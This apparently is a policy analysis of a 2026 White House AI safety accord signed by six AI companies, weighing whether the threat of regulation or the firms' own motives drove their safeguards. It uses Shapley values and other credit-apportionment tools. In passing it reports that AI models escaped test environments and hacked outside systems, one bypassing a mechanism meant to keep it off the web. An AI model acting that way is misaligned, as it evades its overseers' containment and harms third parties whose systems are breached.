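In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 per cent said it would be good to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports these figures and says that a backlash against data centres was a problem for Republicans before the midterm elections on 3 November. The poll shows that legislators had an opportunity to act, but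 not that the public wanted a particular law or that legislators would pass one.

Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy also proposed AI bills in 2026, and opponents blocked both. One senator can stop a bill that its sponsor tries to pass by unanimous consent, so a bill blocked that way may still have plenty of support. Developers therefore have much more to fear from it than from a bill that loses a full vote.

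President Trump was the main reason to doubt that binding rules were coming. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that he had resisted calls for new rules and that his vice president spoke of preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. MAGA Inc., a committee that raises money to support Trump, got some of its biggest personal donations of 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. A company with that kind of access might reasonably have put the chance of a binding federal rule well below 40 per cent.

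### What six companies signed

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The text fits on one page, with a second page for signatures.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of oversight:

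- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
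- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord uses "should" in its provisions, sets no penalties, and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord also states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but that the companies commit to them regardless. The last part is weak evidence against the threat explanation, because companies that signed to avoid a law would willingly say the same thing.

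The people involved disagreed about what the accord was for. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*). If most officials agreed with Sacks, signing made a federal law less likely, which is what the companies would want under the bargaining models. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), published shortly before the signing, warned against letting voluntary commitments substitute for law indefinitely.

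### Deadlines for a promise that had none

In early October Trump announced a task force, led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, to lead the administration's work on AI (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, the task force met the six companies and the White House published the dates they had agreed. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

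| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a dated plan for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping the accord | 31 January 2027 |

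The dates make the accord much easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or it doesn't. They may also increase the legal risk of doing nothing, because a company that has agreed to hire an auditor by a set date is more exposed to a complaint about deceptive practices than one that has only agreed that companies "should" have auditors.

But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor. A company could meet the December deadlines by signing a contract with an auditor without yet deciding what the audit will cover.

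The timing is slight evidence that the accord was not purely political. If it had been meant only to help Republicans in the midterms, officials would have had little reason to hold the companies to dates a month after the elections.

### How the accord compares with the promises of 2023

| | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Seven companies | Six companies |
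| Subject | Eight commitments, including red-teaming, watermarking and bug bounties | Four layers of checks on a company's own controls |
| Models covered | Those more powerful than any already released | Frontier models, during training and use |
| Who learns the results | The public, through reports on major models | The board committee |
| Dates | None | None at first, then December 2026 and January 2027 |
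| Relation to future law | Last until similar regulations come into force | A law may make sense eventually; the companies commit regardless |

The accord is less specific than the 2023 promises about what a company should do, but more specific about who should check. Wang and colleagues drew 30 indicators from the 2023 text, many of them about things the public could see. The accord would yield fewer, and a company could satisfy most of them without publishing anything about its models.

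As with certification in the chemical industry, outside audits may achieve little if companies have promised little that anyone can check. The accord will have this weakness until the companies agree on minimum standards, which they are also supposed to write themselves.

In *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, Deutscher (2026) writes that the six companies had already implemented several of the accord's measures, and that leading developers had internal controls of the kind it describes. Those controls didn't always work. In August, OpenAI disclosed that the model that breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bypassed the mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

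The outside auditor and the board committee are therefore the parts most likely to be new, at least at some companies. California's legislators and OpenAI had both proposed an outside audit earlier, and Illinois will require one from 2028, so federal officials can't take credit for the idea.

A large developer that hires an auditor in December 2026 is doing much the same thing Illinois will require about a year later anyway. The White House can claim credit mainly for getting that company to do it sooner. It has a stronger claim if the federal audit covers more than the Illinois one, or if Congress overrides the Illinois law before 2028 and the companies keep their auditors.

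Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but are not among the accord's six signatories. Both still face whatever federal law may follow, so if they hire auditors and form board committees on the same schedule as the six, the accord probably made little difference. Otherwise it probably did matter, unless the two companies had less need for such checks.

### What companies did alone

Companies also took steps that neither the accord nor, according to summaries of the draft, the Great American AI Act would have required. These steps may be the best evidence for the explanation that credits the firms, because they go beyond any law in prospect.

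OpenAI reportedly paused training and shelved a model. It is hard for outsiders to tell why a company makes such decisions, because companies also shelve models that perform badly or cost too much to run. If internal records showed that the model was commercially promising and that safety staff had objected to it, the decisions would be strong evidence of OpenAI's own motives.

OpenAI also postponed selling shares to the public. Basu reports that Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, and it would give up less by waiting if it could raise that much privately.

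On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI was warned of the danger while the federal threat was weaker and did too little about it. That suggests OpenAI did not have a strong motive of its own to be careful before the summer. It doesn't show that officials caused the later caution, because a real break-in is much more persuasive than a warning of one.

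Anthropic's delay is better documented. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

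Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. But the delay's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and the summer's incidents had exposed weaknesses in both. His statement could be true even if those incidents had influenced the company's thinking over the preceding months.

The six-week delay also did less for public safety than its length suggests, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That figure doesn't measure the commercial cost to Anthropic. A company that releases a model late can lose customers to rivals even if the technology as a whole advances at almost the same pace.

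The threat of regulation does not easily explain the delay, since no official seems to have asked for it and no expected rule would have required it. Anthropic may still have acted partly because it hoped for common rules, as with its first safety framework in 2023. Amodei had been campaigning for the whole industry to slow down, and a company that slows down first makes that proposal more believable to rivals and governments.

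### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic was also trying to write those rules. On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates thought Anthropic's bill was weaker than the main bill before Congress.

The draft did not require evaluators to hold a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic conceded in its 2026 policy that tests often can't show whether a model's risk is high or low, so officials would rarely have the proof they needed. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

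A confidential draft is better evidence than a speech of what a company wants, because the company didn't write it for the public. This draft supports the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to shape the law in its own favour. But the power to block a model, however narrow, goes beyond anything in SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Anthropic may also have started from a position it thought a Republican Congress could accept.

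Anthropic's draft is also some evidence that at least one developer took the prospect of federal legislation seriously in the autumn of 2026. The company is unlikely to have drafted a federal bill if it thought there was no chance that Congress would legislate. Unlike most companies threatened with regulation, though, Anthropic wanted part of the regulation it faced.

### Incidents as a common cause

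The incidents make everything companies did after July hard to interpret. They alarmed voters and legislators, which raised the threat. They also raised *m*, the own-motive level, because they showed developers that their controls had failed, exposed them to claims from the organisations their models had hacked, and worried their customers and staff. Because the incidents increased both the threat and the companies' own caution, the two would have risen together even if neither had influenced the other.

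In the worked example, the company has an own-motive level of 4 before the incidents and sees a 5 per cent chance of a law requiring 10. Afterwards, the most it will accept is 7.8. Three quite different explanations lead to that number, so the outcome alone is weak evidence of the cause.

| What the incidents changed | Own-motive level | Chance of a law | Most the company accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
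| Nothing yet | 4 | 5% | 5.3 |
| Only the threat | 4 | 40% | 7.8 |
| Only the company's own motives | 7.2 | 5% | 7.8 |
| Both | 6 | 20% | 7.8 |

An outsider who sees only the rise from 5.3 to 7.8 can't tell which of the three stories is true. Measuring the threat more accurately would help, because a 40 per cent chance fits only one of them. But the range given earlier for September 2026, 20 to 65 per cent, is too wide to rule out a mixture.

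The stories predict different behaviour if the threat recedes again, so it matters which is true. If Congress loses interest and the chance of a law returns to 5 per cent, the company whose motives never changed will fall back to 5.3, while the company with an own-motive level of 7.2 will stay at 7.8. The third company will settle at about 6.9.

### Details that could separate the two causes

The dates on which companies discovered the incidents are probably more useful than the dates on which they disclosed them. A developer usually knows before officials do that its model has broken into someone else's system. If it tightened its test environments in that interval, it acted before officials had asked for anything. It may have foreseen their reaction, but a company worried mainly about officials would probably work on its explanation as well as its controls.

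| Record | Favours the company's own motives | Favours the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of decisions | The company approved the safeguard before officials learned of the incident | The company approved it after a warning from officials or progress on a bill |
| Drafts of the accord | Companies proposed the auditor and the board committee | Officials added them, or companies tried to weaken them |
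| Requests at meetings | Executives offered measures nobody had asked for | Officials named a measure and said what would follow if companies refused |
| Board papers | The case for the safeguard rests on the incident, customers or liability | The case rests on avoiding a bill |
| Audit contracts | The company was already looking for an auditor in the spring | It began looking after 29 September |

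The drafts of the accord would be especially valuable because published accounts don't establish who wanted it. Basu writes that Trump "extracted" the agreement from the companies, while Zuckerberg described it as something "the whole industry could come to". Both descriptions could be accurate if the president demanded an agreement and the companies chose its terms. Officials would then deserve credit for the accord's existence, and the companies for its content, including its weaknesses.

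The content of each safeguard can also help show why a company adopted it, as it did in the study of metal finishing. Better isolation of test environments is the obvious response to models that escape from them, while legislators had been demanding outside audits and transparency for two years. The accord contains both kinds of measure, and the incidents almost certainly did more than any bill to prompt its clause on hacking. If a company fixed its test environments in August but hired an auditor only when the White House set a date, it probably made the fix for its own reasons and hired the auditor under official pressure.

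A developer learns most from incidents its own models caused, but those incidents raise the threat of a federal law for every large developer. None of the summer's reports described above concerned Nvidia or xAI. If those two strengthened their safeguards as much as Anthropic and OpenAI did, the threat is more likely to have been a cause, though they could also have learned from their rivals' mistakes.

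Anthropic and OpenAI are a poor comparison. Anthropic had more to fear from federal officials, because its relations with the administration were worse and the government had already imposed export controls on its models. It also had a stronger reputation for caution. Under both explanations, we would expect Anthropic to do more than OpenAI, so evidence that it did would not favour either one.

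## Dividing credit when both causes were at work

A company may want a safeguard for its own reasons and fear a law at the same time. Even if all its records became public, we would still have to decide how to divide the credit between the company and the officials. The answer depends partly on whether we mean causal credit, for making a difference, or moral credit, for acting in a way that deserves praise.

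### When motive matters

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) discusses Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices only because it is good for business. We are glad that the grocer does the right thing, but he doesn't deserve much praise for it.

A company's motive matters for causal credit only as evidence of what the company would have done without the threat of regulation. Suppose two companies guard their model weights, one to stop rivals copying its product and the other to keep the model away from terrorists. If both would have done so without the threat, they deserve equal causal credit, but the second deserves more moral credit. The same goes for officials, since a president who threatens a law to get a good headline can influence companies as much as one who fears a catastrophe.

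Moral credit also isn't a fixed amount to share out. Executives who acted from conviction and officials who acted from concern for the public can both deserve full praise for the same safeguard. An official who spent two years on a bill that influenced nobody may deserve moral credit but no causal credit.

Mixed motives are harder to judge. Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, imagines a politician who volunteers at a food bank because it will help her career and because she wants to relieve suffering. Either motive alone would be enough to make her volunteer. Fearnley argues that she deserves praise only if the good motive is robust, meaning that she would still volunteer in a range of fairly normal circumstances. These include some in which the motives conflict, such as a day when the press plans to call her a hypocrite for volunteering.

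This test is stricter than the one for causal credit, which depends only on what the company would do if the threat disappeared. Moral credit also depends on what the company would do if the safeguard hurt it. Anthropic faced something like this in 2026, when it kept its limits on military use after the Defense Department penalised it for them. But it is normal in AI for a rival to release a powerful model first. On Fearnley's test, a company that would drop a safeguard whenever that happened deserves little praise for having it.

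### Seven units from two causes

The company in the worked example provides a safety level of 7. It would choose 4 without the threat, and it would accept 5 if it faced the threat but had no motives of its own.

Lawyers often use the but-for test, in which they ask what would have happened without a particular cause. Removing the threat loses 3 units and removing the company's own motives loses 2, which together account for only 5 of the 7 units.

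To account for the other two units, suppose the seven units are separate measures. The company would adopt two of them only for its own reasons, three only because of the threat, and the remaining two under either cause alone. Those last two are overdetermined, which means the company would still adopt them if one cause were removed, because the other is sufficient.

Courts face the same problem. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) describes two people who carelessly start separate fires, which merge and destroy a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so by the but-for test neither person caused the damage, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts.

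Ferey and Dehez propose using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. To calculate it, we add the causes one at a time, credit each with the difference it makes, and average those credits over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | Own motives add | Threat adds |
|---|---|---|
| Own motives first | 4 | 3 |
| Threat first | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 4 |

The threat therefore gets 4 units and the firm gets 3. Each keeps its units from the but-for test and gets half of the 2 overdetermined units.

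### Which rule to use

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these four conditions. The shares add up to the whole, a cause that never adds anything gets nothing, causes that contribute equally get equal shares, and sharing out each part of the outcome separately gives the same totals as sharing out the whole. The last condition suits safeguards because it lets an investigator deal with one measure at a time.

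The but-for test can also assign too much credit, because if a safeguard needed both causes, each gets full credit for it. Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that counting this way gives unintuitive results when several parties are involved, while admitting to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship".

But officials deciding whether to keep up a threat need the but-for figure. Suppose they could put the same effort into a testing laboratory that would add 3.5 units by itself. The threat has the higher Shapley value, 4 against 3.5, but dropping it would lose only 3 units, so the laboratory would do more good.

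The Shapley value also gives each cause half the credit whether the safeguard needed both causes or either would have been enough. This distinction matters because dropping the threat of regulation would end the safeguard in the first case but leave it in place in the second.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* offers a measure that separates these two cases. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's responsibility is 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch first, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6.

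The measure applies to yes-or-no outcomes, so we have to ask about one safety level at a time. Here the seven units are levels, each including the ones below it.

| Did the company reach this level? | Responsibility of own motives | Responsibility of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Level 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Levels 6 and 7 | 1 | 1 |

Either cause alone would have produced a level of 4, only the threat could have produced 5 by itself, and 6 and 7 needed both. The company's own motives could therefore be partly responsible for a safeguard existing, irrelevant to a modest improvement in it, and essential to its being strict, so an investigator has to say which aspect of the safeguard the credit is for.

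Degrees of responsibility don't add up to 1, so they can't serve as shares of credit. They can also treat unequal causes alike. Ferey and Dehez describe a bridge that collapses under 16 units of weight. A train weighs 10, one person has left a weight of 6 on the bridge, and two others have left 3 each. All three people have a responsibility of 1/2, although the train and the first person's weight would have been enough without the others. The Shapley value gives the first person two-thirds and the others a sixth each. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) similarly criticizes responsibility scores in databases. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) suggests that such scores may be useful for ranking causes even if the numbers mean little.

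I would use the but-for figure to decide whether to keep a threat, the Shapley value to divide causal credit, and degrees of responsibility to check whether a safeguard needed both causes. None of them measures moral credit. American guidance on tort law makes a similar distinction, dividing damages first by causation and then by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez's *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016) shows that a weighted version of the Shapley value matches this procedure.

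### A threat that officials never meant to carry out

If the company in the worked example thinks a bill has a 25 per cent chance of passing, it will accept a level of up to 7, even if officials privately do not intend to pursue the bill. A bluff therefore gets the same causal credit as a sincere threat.

Officials' expectations are a separate question. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the responsibility they could expect to bear, given what they believed before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

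The same reasoning applies to credit. Officials who thought there was a one-in-three chance that the company would believe their bluff could expect to gain 1 unit of safety, even if they actually gained 3. Officials who sincerely threatened a law that no company took seriously get no causal credit, but may deserve some for what they reasonably expected to achieve. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions, so we can't use their measure to judge whether it was right to deceive the company.

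A bluff can also weaken later threats. If the company discovers the bluff and thinks the next bill has a 4 per cent chance of passing instead of 25 per cent, the most it will accept falls from 7 to 5.2. That loss should count against the officials who bluffed.

### A threat that campaigners or voters created

Officials often threaten a law because campaigners or voters have pressed them to. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models activists who can boycott a firm. When a regulator is present, the activists boycott to make government regulation more likely, and the firm regulates itself to pre-empt government regulation.

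Suppose the threat in the worked example needed both campaigners and officials. Removing either group lowers safety by 3 units, and removing the company's own motives still lowers it by 2. Credit under the but-for test now adds up to 8 units, although the safety level is only 7.

The Shapley value for three parties gives the company 3.3 units and the campaigners and the officials 1.8 each. The company's share rose from 3 to 3.3 only because we counted the threat as two parties instead of one. We can avoid this by first dividing the credit between the company and the threat, then dividing the threat's 4 units among those who created it. The campaigners and the officials would then get 2 each.

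Campaigners deserve a larger share of the credit if officials would have done nothing without them, and a smaller share if a bill was already advancing. If the bill's chance of passing was 4 per cent before the campaign and 25 per cent after it, the campaign raised the maximum the company would accept by 1.8 units. A boycott's direct effect on sales counts as one of the company's own motives, but the campaigners still deserve credit for it.

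### A safeguard that averted a stricter law

A voluntary safeguard can make the public less safe if it prevents a better law. If a company stays at a safeguard level of 4 and a bill requiring 10 has a 25 per cent chance of passing, the average outcome is 5.5. The public gains 1.5 units if the company defeats the bill by moving to 7, but loses half a unit if the company defeats it by moving only to 5, even though the company is then doing more than it wanted to.

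In that second case, the officials' threat still did some good, because without it the company would have stayed at 4. But the company's decision to act early did harm, because the public would have been better off on average if the company had waited to see whether the bill passed.

But this requires the safeguard to have reduced the bill's chances. If the bill would have failed anyway, moving to 5 gains a full unit. If the safeguard only weakened the bill, moving to 5 helps as long as the bill still has more than a 10 per cent chance of passing. The experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* don't measure how much a modest programme reduces a particular bill's chances.

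Delay matters too. The published version of *Private Politics and Public Regulation* finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but postpones action. Suppose a law requiring 10 would arrive after two years, but a promise of 7 now delays it by at least three more years. Over five years, the company would average 7 with the promise and 7.6 without it (two years at 4 and three at 10).

Cost matters as well as safety. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that preventing a law may sometimes benefit society because self-regulation can be cheaper to run, provided that companies actually carry it out.

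### The procedure

1. Name the safeguard and say which aspect the credit is for: its existence, timing, content, strictness or survival. Choose a date by which to judge it.
2. Rate the threat as the company saw it before acting. Estimate likelihood and cost separately, and note who created the threat.
3. Run the four tests. Check what the company did before the threat, which companies acted first, how closely the safeguard matches a bill, and what happened when the threat receded. If it returned, check that too.
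4. List the confounders, which are other causes that could produce the same pattern. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, for example, it cited both competition and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.
5. State a range for each party's share, and subtract any loss from a law that the safeguard averted.

*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) offers a useful method for the last step, which divides responsibility for an outcome between two causes and leaves a remainder for background factors. Nobody can observe which causal explanation is true of a particular person, so the method calculates the shares under each explanation and averages them, weighting each by its probability.

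### Credit for published safety frameworks

The aspect to credit here is existence, meaning that twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by March 2025.

The threat was mixed: on the earlier ratings, binding federal rules were unlikely throughout, while the EU's were close to certain.

The tests give different results for different companies. Anthropic had probably begun writing its framework before any official request, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both a request and a rival's example. Most of the seven companies that first promised a framework at Seoul published close to the deadline, after the threat of federal regulation had receded.

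Besides pressure from officials, the main influences that could explain the safeguards are imitation among companies, more capable models and METR, which devised the idea. Apart from the threat of regulation, officials also influenced companies by asking them to act, setting a deadline and making it embarrassing to miss. The calculation therefore first estimates the effect of everything officials did, then separates out the effect of the threat.

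The next table applies the averaging method to a typical company among the seven. The probabilities are my judgements, and I chose one set to be unfavourable to officials and the other to be favourable.

| What would have produced the framework by March 2025 | Officials' share | Unfavourable | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own reasons, but not officials alone | 0 | 40% | 10% |
| Either alone | 1/2 | 20% | 10% |
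| Only both together | 1/2 | 30% | 50% |
| Officials, but not the company's own reasons alone | 1 | 10% | 30% |
| Officials' average share | | 35% | 60% |

The last story has a fairly low probability even in the favourable column. Nearly half of the companies that first promised a framework at Seoul did not publish one, so official pressure was often not enough to make companies keep that promise.

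Rougher judgements for the other five companies complete the calculation.

| Companies | Officials' share of each framework | Frameworks credited to officials |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0–30% | 0–0.3 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 20–50% | 0.4–1.0 |
| Magic, Nvidia | 0–30% | 0–0.6 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | 35–60% | 2.5–4.2 |
| All twelve | 24–51% | 2.9–6.1 |

Officials therefore deserve about a quarter to a half of the causal credit for the frameworks' existence. If the threat of regulation accounts for a quarter to a half of the officials' influence, its share of the total credit is about 6 to 25 per cent. Some of the remaining credit belongs to METR rather than the companies.

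Officials have a weaker claim to credit for how strict the frameworks are. METR found that all twelve include safeguards on releasing a model, but only eight say when the company would halt development. The four that don't are from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, all of which had promised at Seoul not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. California's legislators deserve most of the credit for the legal duty to follow a framework.

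The range for existence depends heavily on the finding that the Seoul deadline influenced the seven later companies. If internal records showed that these companies were copying their rivals and would have published by March 2025 anyway, the officials' share for those seven might fall to between 5 and 20 per cent. The officials' share for all twelve would then fall to between 6 and 28 per cent.

An error about Anthropic could matter just as much in the other direction. Suppose records showed that officials had privately asked Anthropic for a framework before it began writing, and that the officials deserved 50 to 80 per cent of the credit for it. If this changed only the credit for Anthropic's own framework, the officials' overall share would rise slightly, to between 28 and 55 per cent. But other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If Anthropic's example deserves half of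 the remaining credit for the other eleven frameworks, after the officials' existing share is taken out, officials would also deserve 50 to 80 per cent of that half. Their overall share would then be between 45 and 72 per cent.
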